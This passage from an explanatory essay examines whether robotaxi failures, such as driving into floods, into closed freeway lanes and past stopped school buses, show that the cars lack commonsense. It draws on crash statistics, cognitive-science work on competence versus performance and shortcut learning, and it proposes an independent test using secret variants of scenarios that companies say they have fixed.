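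The moral argument behind this is strong. A broken leg hurts as much whether a computer error or a drunk driver caused it. Suppose a city can have either 100 ordinary injuries a year, or 15 ordinary ones and 5 bizarre ones. Choosing the first because the bizarre ones are disturbing means 80 more people get hurt. If the city chose the second, those 80 people wouldn't know they had been spared, and no video would show the injuries they avoided, while a video of a car driving into a flood could exist.

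Odd failures still deserve extra attention, partly because cars with the same software can all fail together. In early April 2026, robotaxis belonging to Apollo Go, a Chinese operator, suddenly stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. If 4,000 human drivers each had a 1 in 4,000 chance of stalling at a junction on any given day, an average of one would stall each day, and the city would hardly notice. If 4,000 robotaxis shared a fault that had a 1 in 4,000 chance each day of stalling them all, the average number of stalls would be the same, but they would all happen at once, about once every 11 years on average, and perhaps block ambulances across the city.

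The second fleet would also have a spotless record for most of that time. Waymo's confidence intervals treat crashes as independent, which is reasonable for rear-end collisions, but the intervals don't account for a shared fault that nothing has yet triggered. An earthquake might trigger one, as San Francisco's blackout did on a smaller scale.

Odd failures can also reveal a danger before it appears in the crash counts. The freeway entries showed, before anyone got hurt, that Waymo's cars could drive into places where people were working on foot. Such early evidence matters most when a company moves into new conditions, because its crash record comes from different ones.

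People also have a harder time protecting themselves from a car whose mistakes they cannot anticipate. Pedestrians learn to watch for drivers looking at their phones, but they have no such experience with a car that has misread a scene. If this were a large problem on ordinary streets, other drivers would presumably run into Waymos unusually often, but Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos at a rate 40% below the rate for human drivers. With only 13 such crashes, the true difference could be anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher. Unpredictability may still matter in rarer situations, such as when a car is stopped beside a freeway ramp.

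All three reasons concern how many people the cars may hurt in the future. They don't make an injury from a strange cause worse than any other, so it makes sense to count every injury equally and then add an estimate of the risk that the odd failures reveal. Giving those failures extra weight for being odd would count the same risk twice.

Public reaction complicates this, because one shocking crash can end a program that was preventing ordinary crashes. Teoh and colleagues point out that the crashes in Tempe and on 5th Street were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down Uber's and Cruise's programs. Cruise's crash rate gives little reason to think that its closure led to many more deaths, but closing Waymo's service over a similar crash might.

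Regulators seldom have to choose between accepting every failure and banning the cars. Waymo cites modeling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. That is a reason to release the cars before they are perfect everywhere, but a company can still withdraw them from places where they are failing. When California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, it let the cars keep driving on surface streets, the only roads covered by Waymo's 82% figure.

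## Whether these errors show a lack of understanding

Waymo's crash record shows that its cars avoid most ordinary crashes, but it doesn't explain why the same cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes. A common explanation is that they don't understand what their sensors detect. In its full form, the argument has four steps:

1. The cars make errors that no competent human driver would make.
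2. The best explanation for these errors is that the cars lack commonsense.
3. Repairing the errors one at a time cannot supply commonsense.
4. So driving dependably everywhere requires something closer to general intelligence.

Few of the people who defend part of this argument defend all of it.

### Who makes the argument, and who rejects it

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, blames edge cases. Nobody can list all the unusual things that happen on a road, and a system that learns from examples does badly in situations unlike those examples. Marcus had used a parade to make the same point in a 2016 interview. A person who has hardly ever seen a parade can still work out that there are a lot of people and that it would be best to wait, but a car may fail to match the crowd to anything it has learned about individual pedestrians.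 Marcus reprinted the interview in August 2023, after a Cruise car got stuck in wet concrete. Marcus conceded that snow and rain had become less of a problem by then, but argued that safety still depended "too much on the vagaries of data, and not enough on reasoning."

Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the AI in a car cannot "understand" a situation, its context, or the unseen factors that a person would take into account. Cummings argued that estimating probabilities cannot replace judgment, and that neural networks struggle with basic operations when the world doesn't match their training data. As a remedy, Cummings proposed more testing and regulation, not general intelligence.

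In Physics Today's *Q&A* (September 2026), Cummings stresses that neural networks are unpredictable and notes that a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. The comparison with cars is loose, because chatbots vary mostly as a result of choosing their words partly at random, which driving software doesn't have to do. A better example, from the earlier essay, is that a car may behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because the angle of the sun has changed.

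Igal Raichelgauz gives the clearest recent statement of the argument in *Autonomous cars need common sense*. Raichelgauz praises Waymo's safety record but says the cars "still fail in ways that no human would," citing the 2026 recalls over floods and freeway construction. Raichelgauz separates perception, prediction and planning from understanding, judgment and reasoning, so a car could be good at the first three and still lack commonsense. Raichelgauz runs Autobrains, a company in the same industry, and so has a commercial reason to think the market leader is missing something.

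Critics of the argument usually start with human drivers. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, complains that people judge the whole technology by a robotaxi's mistake, but see drivers who text through intersections or fall asleep at the wheel as tragic but familiar. "The human driver is the control group," Defant writes. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, blames this double standard on the widespread illusion of being an above-average driver.

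### Errors that people often, rarely or never make

People often drive into flood water, so a robotaxi that does so is making a mistake humans also make, even if it looks absurd. People also often pass stopped school buses and misjudge whether another driver will pull out. Wendy Ju, who studies how people interact with robots, said in The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026) that the cars have trouble "because every driver has issues around school buses."

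Other errors are rare among sober, attentive drivers. These include driving past workers with flags into wet concrete, steering slowly into a pole in plain view, and trying to overtake police cars that are holding back traffic. Such errors are most of the good evidence for the claim that the cars fail in unusual ways.

People drive so much that it is hard to tell which mistakes they make rarely and which they never make. Americans drive 271 million miles, Waymo's driverless total, about every 45 minutes. If they made a mistake once in that distance, it would happen about 12,000 times a year, and most cases would go unnoticed unless they caused a crash or somebody filmed them. A single strange video is therefore weak evidence that a fleet is worse than people. The entries into closed freeway lanes are better evidence because there were 13 in April and May 2026 alone, although some happened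 together.

In the few errors that seem to have no human equivalent, the inhuman part is how the car arrived at the action. People also pass school buses and drag pedestrians, but nobody stops for a school bus, sees its stop arm, and then drives on to get out of the bus's way. It is equally hard to imagine a calm driver watching a woman cross the street, hitting her, and then pulling over with her under the car.

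No competent human would therefore make some of these errors, but this is true only if the description of an error includes its cause. This weakens the argument, because its second step is supposed to establish that cause.

The choice of human comparison matters too. Cameron Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Defant's control group, ordinary drivers, avoids this and is the right comparison for deciding whether the cars make roads safer, but it is less useful for finding out what the cars lack. Drunk drivers hit poles even though they know what poles are. Their crashes show that a driver can fail badly without lacking any knowledge, and the same could be true of a car, but they don't show that the car knows what a pole is.

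### Other explanations for the same errors

These failures are evidence of missing commonsense only if it explains them better than more ordinary faults do. The table sorts some of the main cases by their most likely cause. The school bus failures of fall 2025 appear twice because an update and a ranking of goals both contributed.

| Cause | Cases | Would commonsense have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS did not detect or recognize the hazard | Zoox in heavy smoke; probably the Phoenix ramp closures | Partly, because drivers who expect a hazard look for it |
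| It detected the hazard but ranked another goal higher | School buses in fall 2025; probably the San Antonio flood | Yes, if it had shaped the ranking |
| It recorded the wrong state after a crash | Cruise on 5th Street | Yes, but so would the correct point of impact |
| An update introduced a fault | Articulated bus; school buses in fall 2025 | Perhaps, but the cars had managed without the fault before |
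| A person made a mistake | Remote assistant's answer about a school bus in January 2026 | No, since the assistant presumably had it |
| The ADS detected the objects but not what they meant | Freeway traffic break; car parked where firefighters needed to raise a ladder | Yes |

Only the last row clearly favors the commonsense explanation. The failures in the other rows could also be blamed on missing commonsense, but so could almost any failure, because a driver with enough commonsense would have caught nearly any fault, whatever its cause. Missing commonsense is therefore a poor explanation unless it also predicts something. It does predict that a car will fail in many situations that look different but mean the same thing, whereas an ordinary software fault should cause trouble only when its particular trigger occurs.

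Cummings told The Verge that the school bus failures had "all the hallmarks of problems when you change architecture," and suspected that Waymo was moving toward end-to-end learning. This explanation doesn't depend on missing commonsense. Waymo's recall filing partly supports it, because Waymo attributed the failures there to a release that changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. But the filing doesn't establish a move to end-to-end learning, and Waymo says publicly that it uses a mixture of approaches.

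A fault that arrives with an update is hard to explain by a lack of commonsense, because the cars presumably had no more commonsense before the update, when they didn't have the fault. Still, the update shows how fragile their earlier good behavior was, since a person can change how they guess other drivers' intentions without forgetting what a school bus is for.

Marcus's focus on novelty also fits some of the cases badly. He called the wet concrete a "novel edge case," but the cones and workers around it were ordinary, and a driver who obeyed them would never have reached the concrete. Sullivan (2026), in *As AI enters the real world, it’s going to crash into the Plateau Effect*, notes that construction is hardly rare on highways. If a car fails in scenes its fleet encounters every day, a shortage of examples is an unlikely cause. The software may instead have learned the wrong thing from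 plenty of examples, or learned the right thing and given it too little weight.

### When a wrong priority is a misunderstanding

A company can describe an error as a problem of priorities, which sounds less serious than a failure to understand. Sometimes the two really are different. A driver who is late for work might pass a stopped school bus despite knowing that children may be crossing. More knowledge would not help, because the driver cares too little about the risk.

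One way to tell which kind of error a car made is to ask whether it would have acted differently with the facts right. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's software classified the car as being in the bus's way. If it had represented the bus as holding back traffic so that children could cross, the car would have had no reason to move out of the way, and the order of the two goals would not have mattered. So the error was a misunderstanding of the scene, which the order of the goals then made dangerous. Waymo changed that order, which could stop the cars from passing buses without correcting the misunderstanding.

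The San Antonio flood case is less clear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping on a fast road carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a rear-end crash, and that getting swept away is 50 times as harmful. Driving on then makes sense only if the chance that the water is deep enough to sweep the car away is below 1 in 50,000. No sensible person would be that confident about a flooded road. A planner that drives on must therefore be using a bad estimate of the water or the harm, which would be a gap in its physical knowledge, unless its estimates are good and its designers set the penalty for sudden stops too high.

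Every engineer at Waymo knows why school buses have stop arms. A person brings such knowledge to every decision without trying, but the engineers' knowledge affects a car only where somebody has thought to put it into the software or the training data. In this sense even a badly set number can be a failure of understanding, but the failure lies in getting what the engineers understand into the car.

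### What a failure shows about an ability

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the knowledge or ability a creature has, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that people who compare humans with machines usually neglect this distinction. In experiments, babies stare longer at an object floating in midair than at one resting on a surface, because they expect unsupported objects to fall. Yet they drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, perhaps because they can't control their hands well.

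Allowing for such limits doesn't always reveal a hidden ability. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never learn to speak, but this might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, so the difference from human children appears to be real.

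Some of the driverless cars' failures, like the babies' clumsiness, may not show a lack of understanding. A robotaxi can't remove a traffic cone from its hood, whatever it knows about cones, because it has no hands. The Cruise car on 5th Street couldn't get a good lidar view of a person lying against its bumper. Such limits don't as easily explain why a car tries to pass a line of patrol cars in plain view.

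Firestone suggests, among other things, making comparisons fairer by giving people the machine's limits. Image-recognition networks had become notorious for labeling meaningless patterns as objects such as crossword puzzles, but they could only choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, their choices matched the network's more often than chance would predict.

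Waymo's remote assistants work under similar limits. They see the scene through cameras and can sometimes answer only yes or no. The NTSB described a case in which an assistant gave a wrong answer about a school bus's signals, but nobody concluded that the assistant didn't know what a school bus was.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the same distinction to language models in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for assuming that a failure always reveals a missing ability, when something unrelated may have kept the model from using an ability it has. Two of the obstacles they describe have close parallels in cars.

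The first is too little computation. An experimental model had to fill in a blank in a sentence about lamps made by putting glow sticks in jars. The speaker needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. The model favored "jars" when it ran few internal steps but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", when it ran more. A car has to decide within a fraction of a second, using smaller versions of models that are too big to fit on board. It may therefore fail at something the full-size model could do with more time.

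The second obstacle is interference. A network can learn a general method of addition and still give wrong answers for a while because answers it memorized earlier interfere with the method. Waymo gives a similar account of the school buses, in which the software stopped the car correctly and then a different feature overrode the stop.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism," the assumption that a machine isn't really competent if it works differently from a person. A car that calculated a flood's depth from a precise map of the road's height might judge the depth better than a swimmer could, even without a swimmer's familiarity with water. They care more about how general a method is than how closely it resembles human thinking. A program that looks up sums in a giant table can't add, because it fails on any sum outside the table. By that standard, a car doesn't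 learn about poles from having a hard edge put around every known pole on its map.

The defense that a car has knowledge it failed to use also has limits. Unused knowledge doesn't protect a student crossing in front of a bus. And a company could excuse any failure by saying that something kept the car from using what it knew, just as a critic can blame any failure on missing commonsense. Psychologists who studied babies had to design tests that didn't depend on the babies' clumsy hands, and then show that the babies had the knowledge. A developer could run a similar test by repeating a failure in simulation with perfect detection or more computing time. If the car then drives correctly, the excuse is justified.

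### Whether repairs can add up to commonsense

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation of why software that usually performs very well occasionally makes ridiculous mistakes. They define a shortcut as a rule that works on data similar to the training data but fails on data that differ in some systematic way. In a simple demonstration, they trained a network to tell stars from moons, using pictures that always had stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the shapes changed places, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes.

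More serious systems have done this too. One that detected pneumonia in X-rays relied partly on how common pneumonia was at each hospital, which it identified from cues such as a metal token visible on the scan. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

The miles a driverless fleet drives mostly resemble miles it has already driven, so a good record doesn't show whether its software relies on a shortcut. A car that had learned "a smooth, empty surface is road" would drive correctly nearly everywhere, as would a car that represented what surfaces are made of. The two would behave differently only at a flood or a patch of wet concrete. Outsiders don't know whether Waymo's or Cruise's software learned anything like this rule, but it would explain both the low crash rate and some of the oddest failures.

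Animals and people use shortcuts too. Rats once seemed to find their way through a maze by the color of its walls, which was surprising because rats have poor color vision. They turned out to be smelling the paint. A human driver who enters a flood because the car in front got through is also using a shortcut.

Geirhos and colleagues warn that making a dataset many times larger doesn't remove its shortcuts, because the misleading patterns grow along with it. This supports the claim that a company can't reach commonsense just by driving more miles and fixing what goes wrong, though better-chosen data might still help. Firestone describes an experiment with networks that classified images by texture, so they labeled a cat with an elephant's skin an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues retrained them on pictures whose texture gave no clue to the object, and the networks learned to use shape.

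Developers are trying to do something similar in simulation. According to Axios' *Future of Mobility*, Waymo can now generate scenes ranging from tornadoes to wandering elephants. Although few of its cars will ever meet an elephant, such scenes are worth simulating if they teach the software to be careful around anything huge and unfamiliar. But Koopman says that even the best simulators cannot anticipate every random hazard. Cummings says that only testing can show whether simulated worlds are good enough, "and we are not doing enough testing."

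The other approach is to start with a model that has already learned about the world from text and pictures. Waymo says its vision-language model gives the rest of the software "hints" in situations far outside its usual training data, such as an officer's hand signals at a crash. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a Waymo researcher described showing Gemini a rare and dangerous road scene, which it interpreted correctly, picking out a distant gas station as well. The researcher concluded that such models generalize well to rare events.

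These models make some older arguments out of date. In The Gradient's *Are Self-Driving Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?*, from 2021, Steve Shwartz wrote that nobody knew how to build commonsense into computers, so developers had to anticipate every situation and either write code or find training examples for it. Developers now have other options. Marcus made a similar argument in 2016, when he said that the systems were "just memorizing things."

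But a model that describes a scene correctly may still fail to drive through it safely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that one success doesn't prove an ability, just as one failure doesn't disprove it. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that the models are slow, reason poorly about space, and can overlook objects or invent ones that aren't there. Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo told Axios that even the best models still hallucinate, and that you can't hit refresh in a car as you can with a chatbot.

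The recalls are also mixed evidence. In the floods and freeway entries of 2026, either Waymo's vision-language model did not recognize the scenes in time, or the planner gave too little weight to the model's hints. Patching the software for each recall has not given the cars commonsense about closed roads, but the record doesn't rule out that broader training could.

### Lacking commonsense and needing it

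Even if the cars lack commonsense, they may not need it. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers because most ordinary crashes come from inattention, speed or alcohol. In routine traffic, fast reactions and constant attention evidently matter more than commonsense.

Shwartz pointed out that the need for commonsense depends on the operational design domain, the conditions in which a car is designed to drive. A shuttle that runs back and forth on one street at 5 mph will meet few surprises, and its slow speed makes it unlikely to hurt anyone when it does. A taxi in a large city meets many more, and a car that could drive anywhere could meet any of them. In a later article, quoted in a reader's comment on his newsletter, Marcus similarly wrote that Waymo operated in a few very well-mapped cities with mostly good weather.

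Companies have three main substitutes for commonsense. They can limit where and when the cars drive, which leaves riders without service during storms and without faster freeway routes. They can make the cars stop when uncertain, which has blocked ambulances and fire engines. They can provide human help, which can be wrong and which arrived too slowly when San Francisco lost power. Cummings told Physics Today that remote operators are "babysitting" the cars, so none of them is truly self-driving. Whether that is true depends on how often remote operators make decisions the cars could not, which the companies have not disclosed.

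These substitutes also depend on a person or system recognizing trouble, so they don't help when the software mistakes an unexpectedly closed lane for an open one. Driving slowly is the exception, because it reduces the harm even if nobody has noticed a problem. Shwartz's shuttle is so safe because it is slow, but its low speed also makes it impractical for most people for trips such as getting to the airport.

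The last step of the argument, from commonsense to general intelligence, is the weakest. A horse will often balk at water when it can't see the bottom, and nobody thinks horses have general intelligence. A horse might have done better than the Waymo in San Antonio, but it wouldn't know what a stop arm is for. The physical part of commonsense may therefore be solvable with fairly narrow methods, such as measuring the depth of water or avoiding any surface the car can't identify. The practical and social parts are harder because they depend on knowing what a ladder truck needs or why police cars are weaving across a freeway.

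Driving dependably "everywhere" is also a high standard. People don't meet it, and sensible ones stay at home in an ice storm. A car that has to handle every road in all weather, without remote help, may well need very broad knowledge. The driverless taxis now in service don't have to do that. Several of Waymo's rivals say their end-to-end systems can reason like humans, according to Axios. If that approach succeeds, future cars may contain something close to general intelligence because that was the easiest way to build them, even if a narrower system would have been enough.

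### A test with unseen variants

Much of the dispute is about whether fixing a failure teaches the car something general. To measure this, an independent laboratory could take a failure that a company says it has fixed, write new variants of the situation, keep them secret from the developers, and test the car on them.

School buses would be a good place to start. Some variants should look different but call for the same response:

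- a church van with its hazard lights on, letting children out onto the road
- a school bus with a broken stop arm, whose driver is holding up a hand
- a crossing guard stopping traffic while a bus waits around the corner

Other test cases should look much the same but call for a different response, such as a school bus on the back of a tow truck with its stop arm hanging open. Without these cases, a car that stopped for everything would get a perfect score.

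Licensed drivers who are sober and paying attention would face the same scenes on a test track or in a simulator. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, explains that such controls are necessary because a "material improvement" is easier to achieve for a car that starts out ten times worse than it needs to be. A second group of drivers could see only what the car's cameras show and choose only from the actions open to the car. If they failed as often as the software, these limits on what the car can see and do would explain the failures better than missing commonsense.

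The laboratory would compare each driver's results on the original situation with those on the variants. If the repair was narrow, the car should handle the original almost perfectly and do much worse on the variants, while the human drivers do about equally well on both. If the car has learned what a stopped school bus means, its results should drop no more than theirs. Testing the software from before the repair would show how much of any success was new. The laboratory would need many different variants, because the same software tends to make the same mistake and repeating one variant would therefore add little. If the car failed 20 of 100 variants and the typical human driver failed 5, the difference would be very unlikely to result from chance.

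The company would have to lend its software, and each set of variants would work only once, because developers could train on it afterward. Good results with school buses would also be weak evidence that the software can handle floods, so the laboratory would have to repeat the test for several kinds of failure.

Some recent tests have some of what is needed to tell whether these errors show a lack of understanding. Cummings told Physics Today about driving recent cars toward an inflatable dummy at 40 mph on a test track, a couple of hundred times. One system on the market could not reliably detect the dummy. The testers were independent, but the cars had driver assistance rather than being driverless, and the test measured detection, not understanding. In Austin, Waymo tested its cars on seven makes of school bus. The differences among the buses were real, but Waymo knew about them and used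 the session to improve its software.

Raichelgauz proposes measuring commonsense continuously in routine driving, for example by checking whether a car anticipates that a child near the curb may run out. This would produce far more data than waiting for failures. In Santa Monica, it would have prompted scrutiny of the car's speed outside the school before the girl ran into the road. But a car could learn to slow down near children at curbs as one more pattern, and Raichelgauz wants to distinguish learned patterns from understanding. Testing with secret variants does this better.

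The most similar earlier experiments tested language models. Webb and colleagues found that the models matched or beat the average person on new letter puzzles, in which a change to one string of letters has to be applied to another. Lewis and Mitchell then gave the models the same kind of puzzle with the alphabet in a different order, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the puzzles with the reordered alphabet also required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code.

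A test of driverless cars would probably lead to the same dispute, with the company blaming a sensor for every failure. The laboratory could prepare by rerunning each failed variant in simulation, with every object correctly located and labeled. If the car then stopped for the children, the company would be right about the sensor, but if it drove on, better sensors would not be enough to fix the failure.
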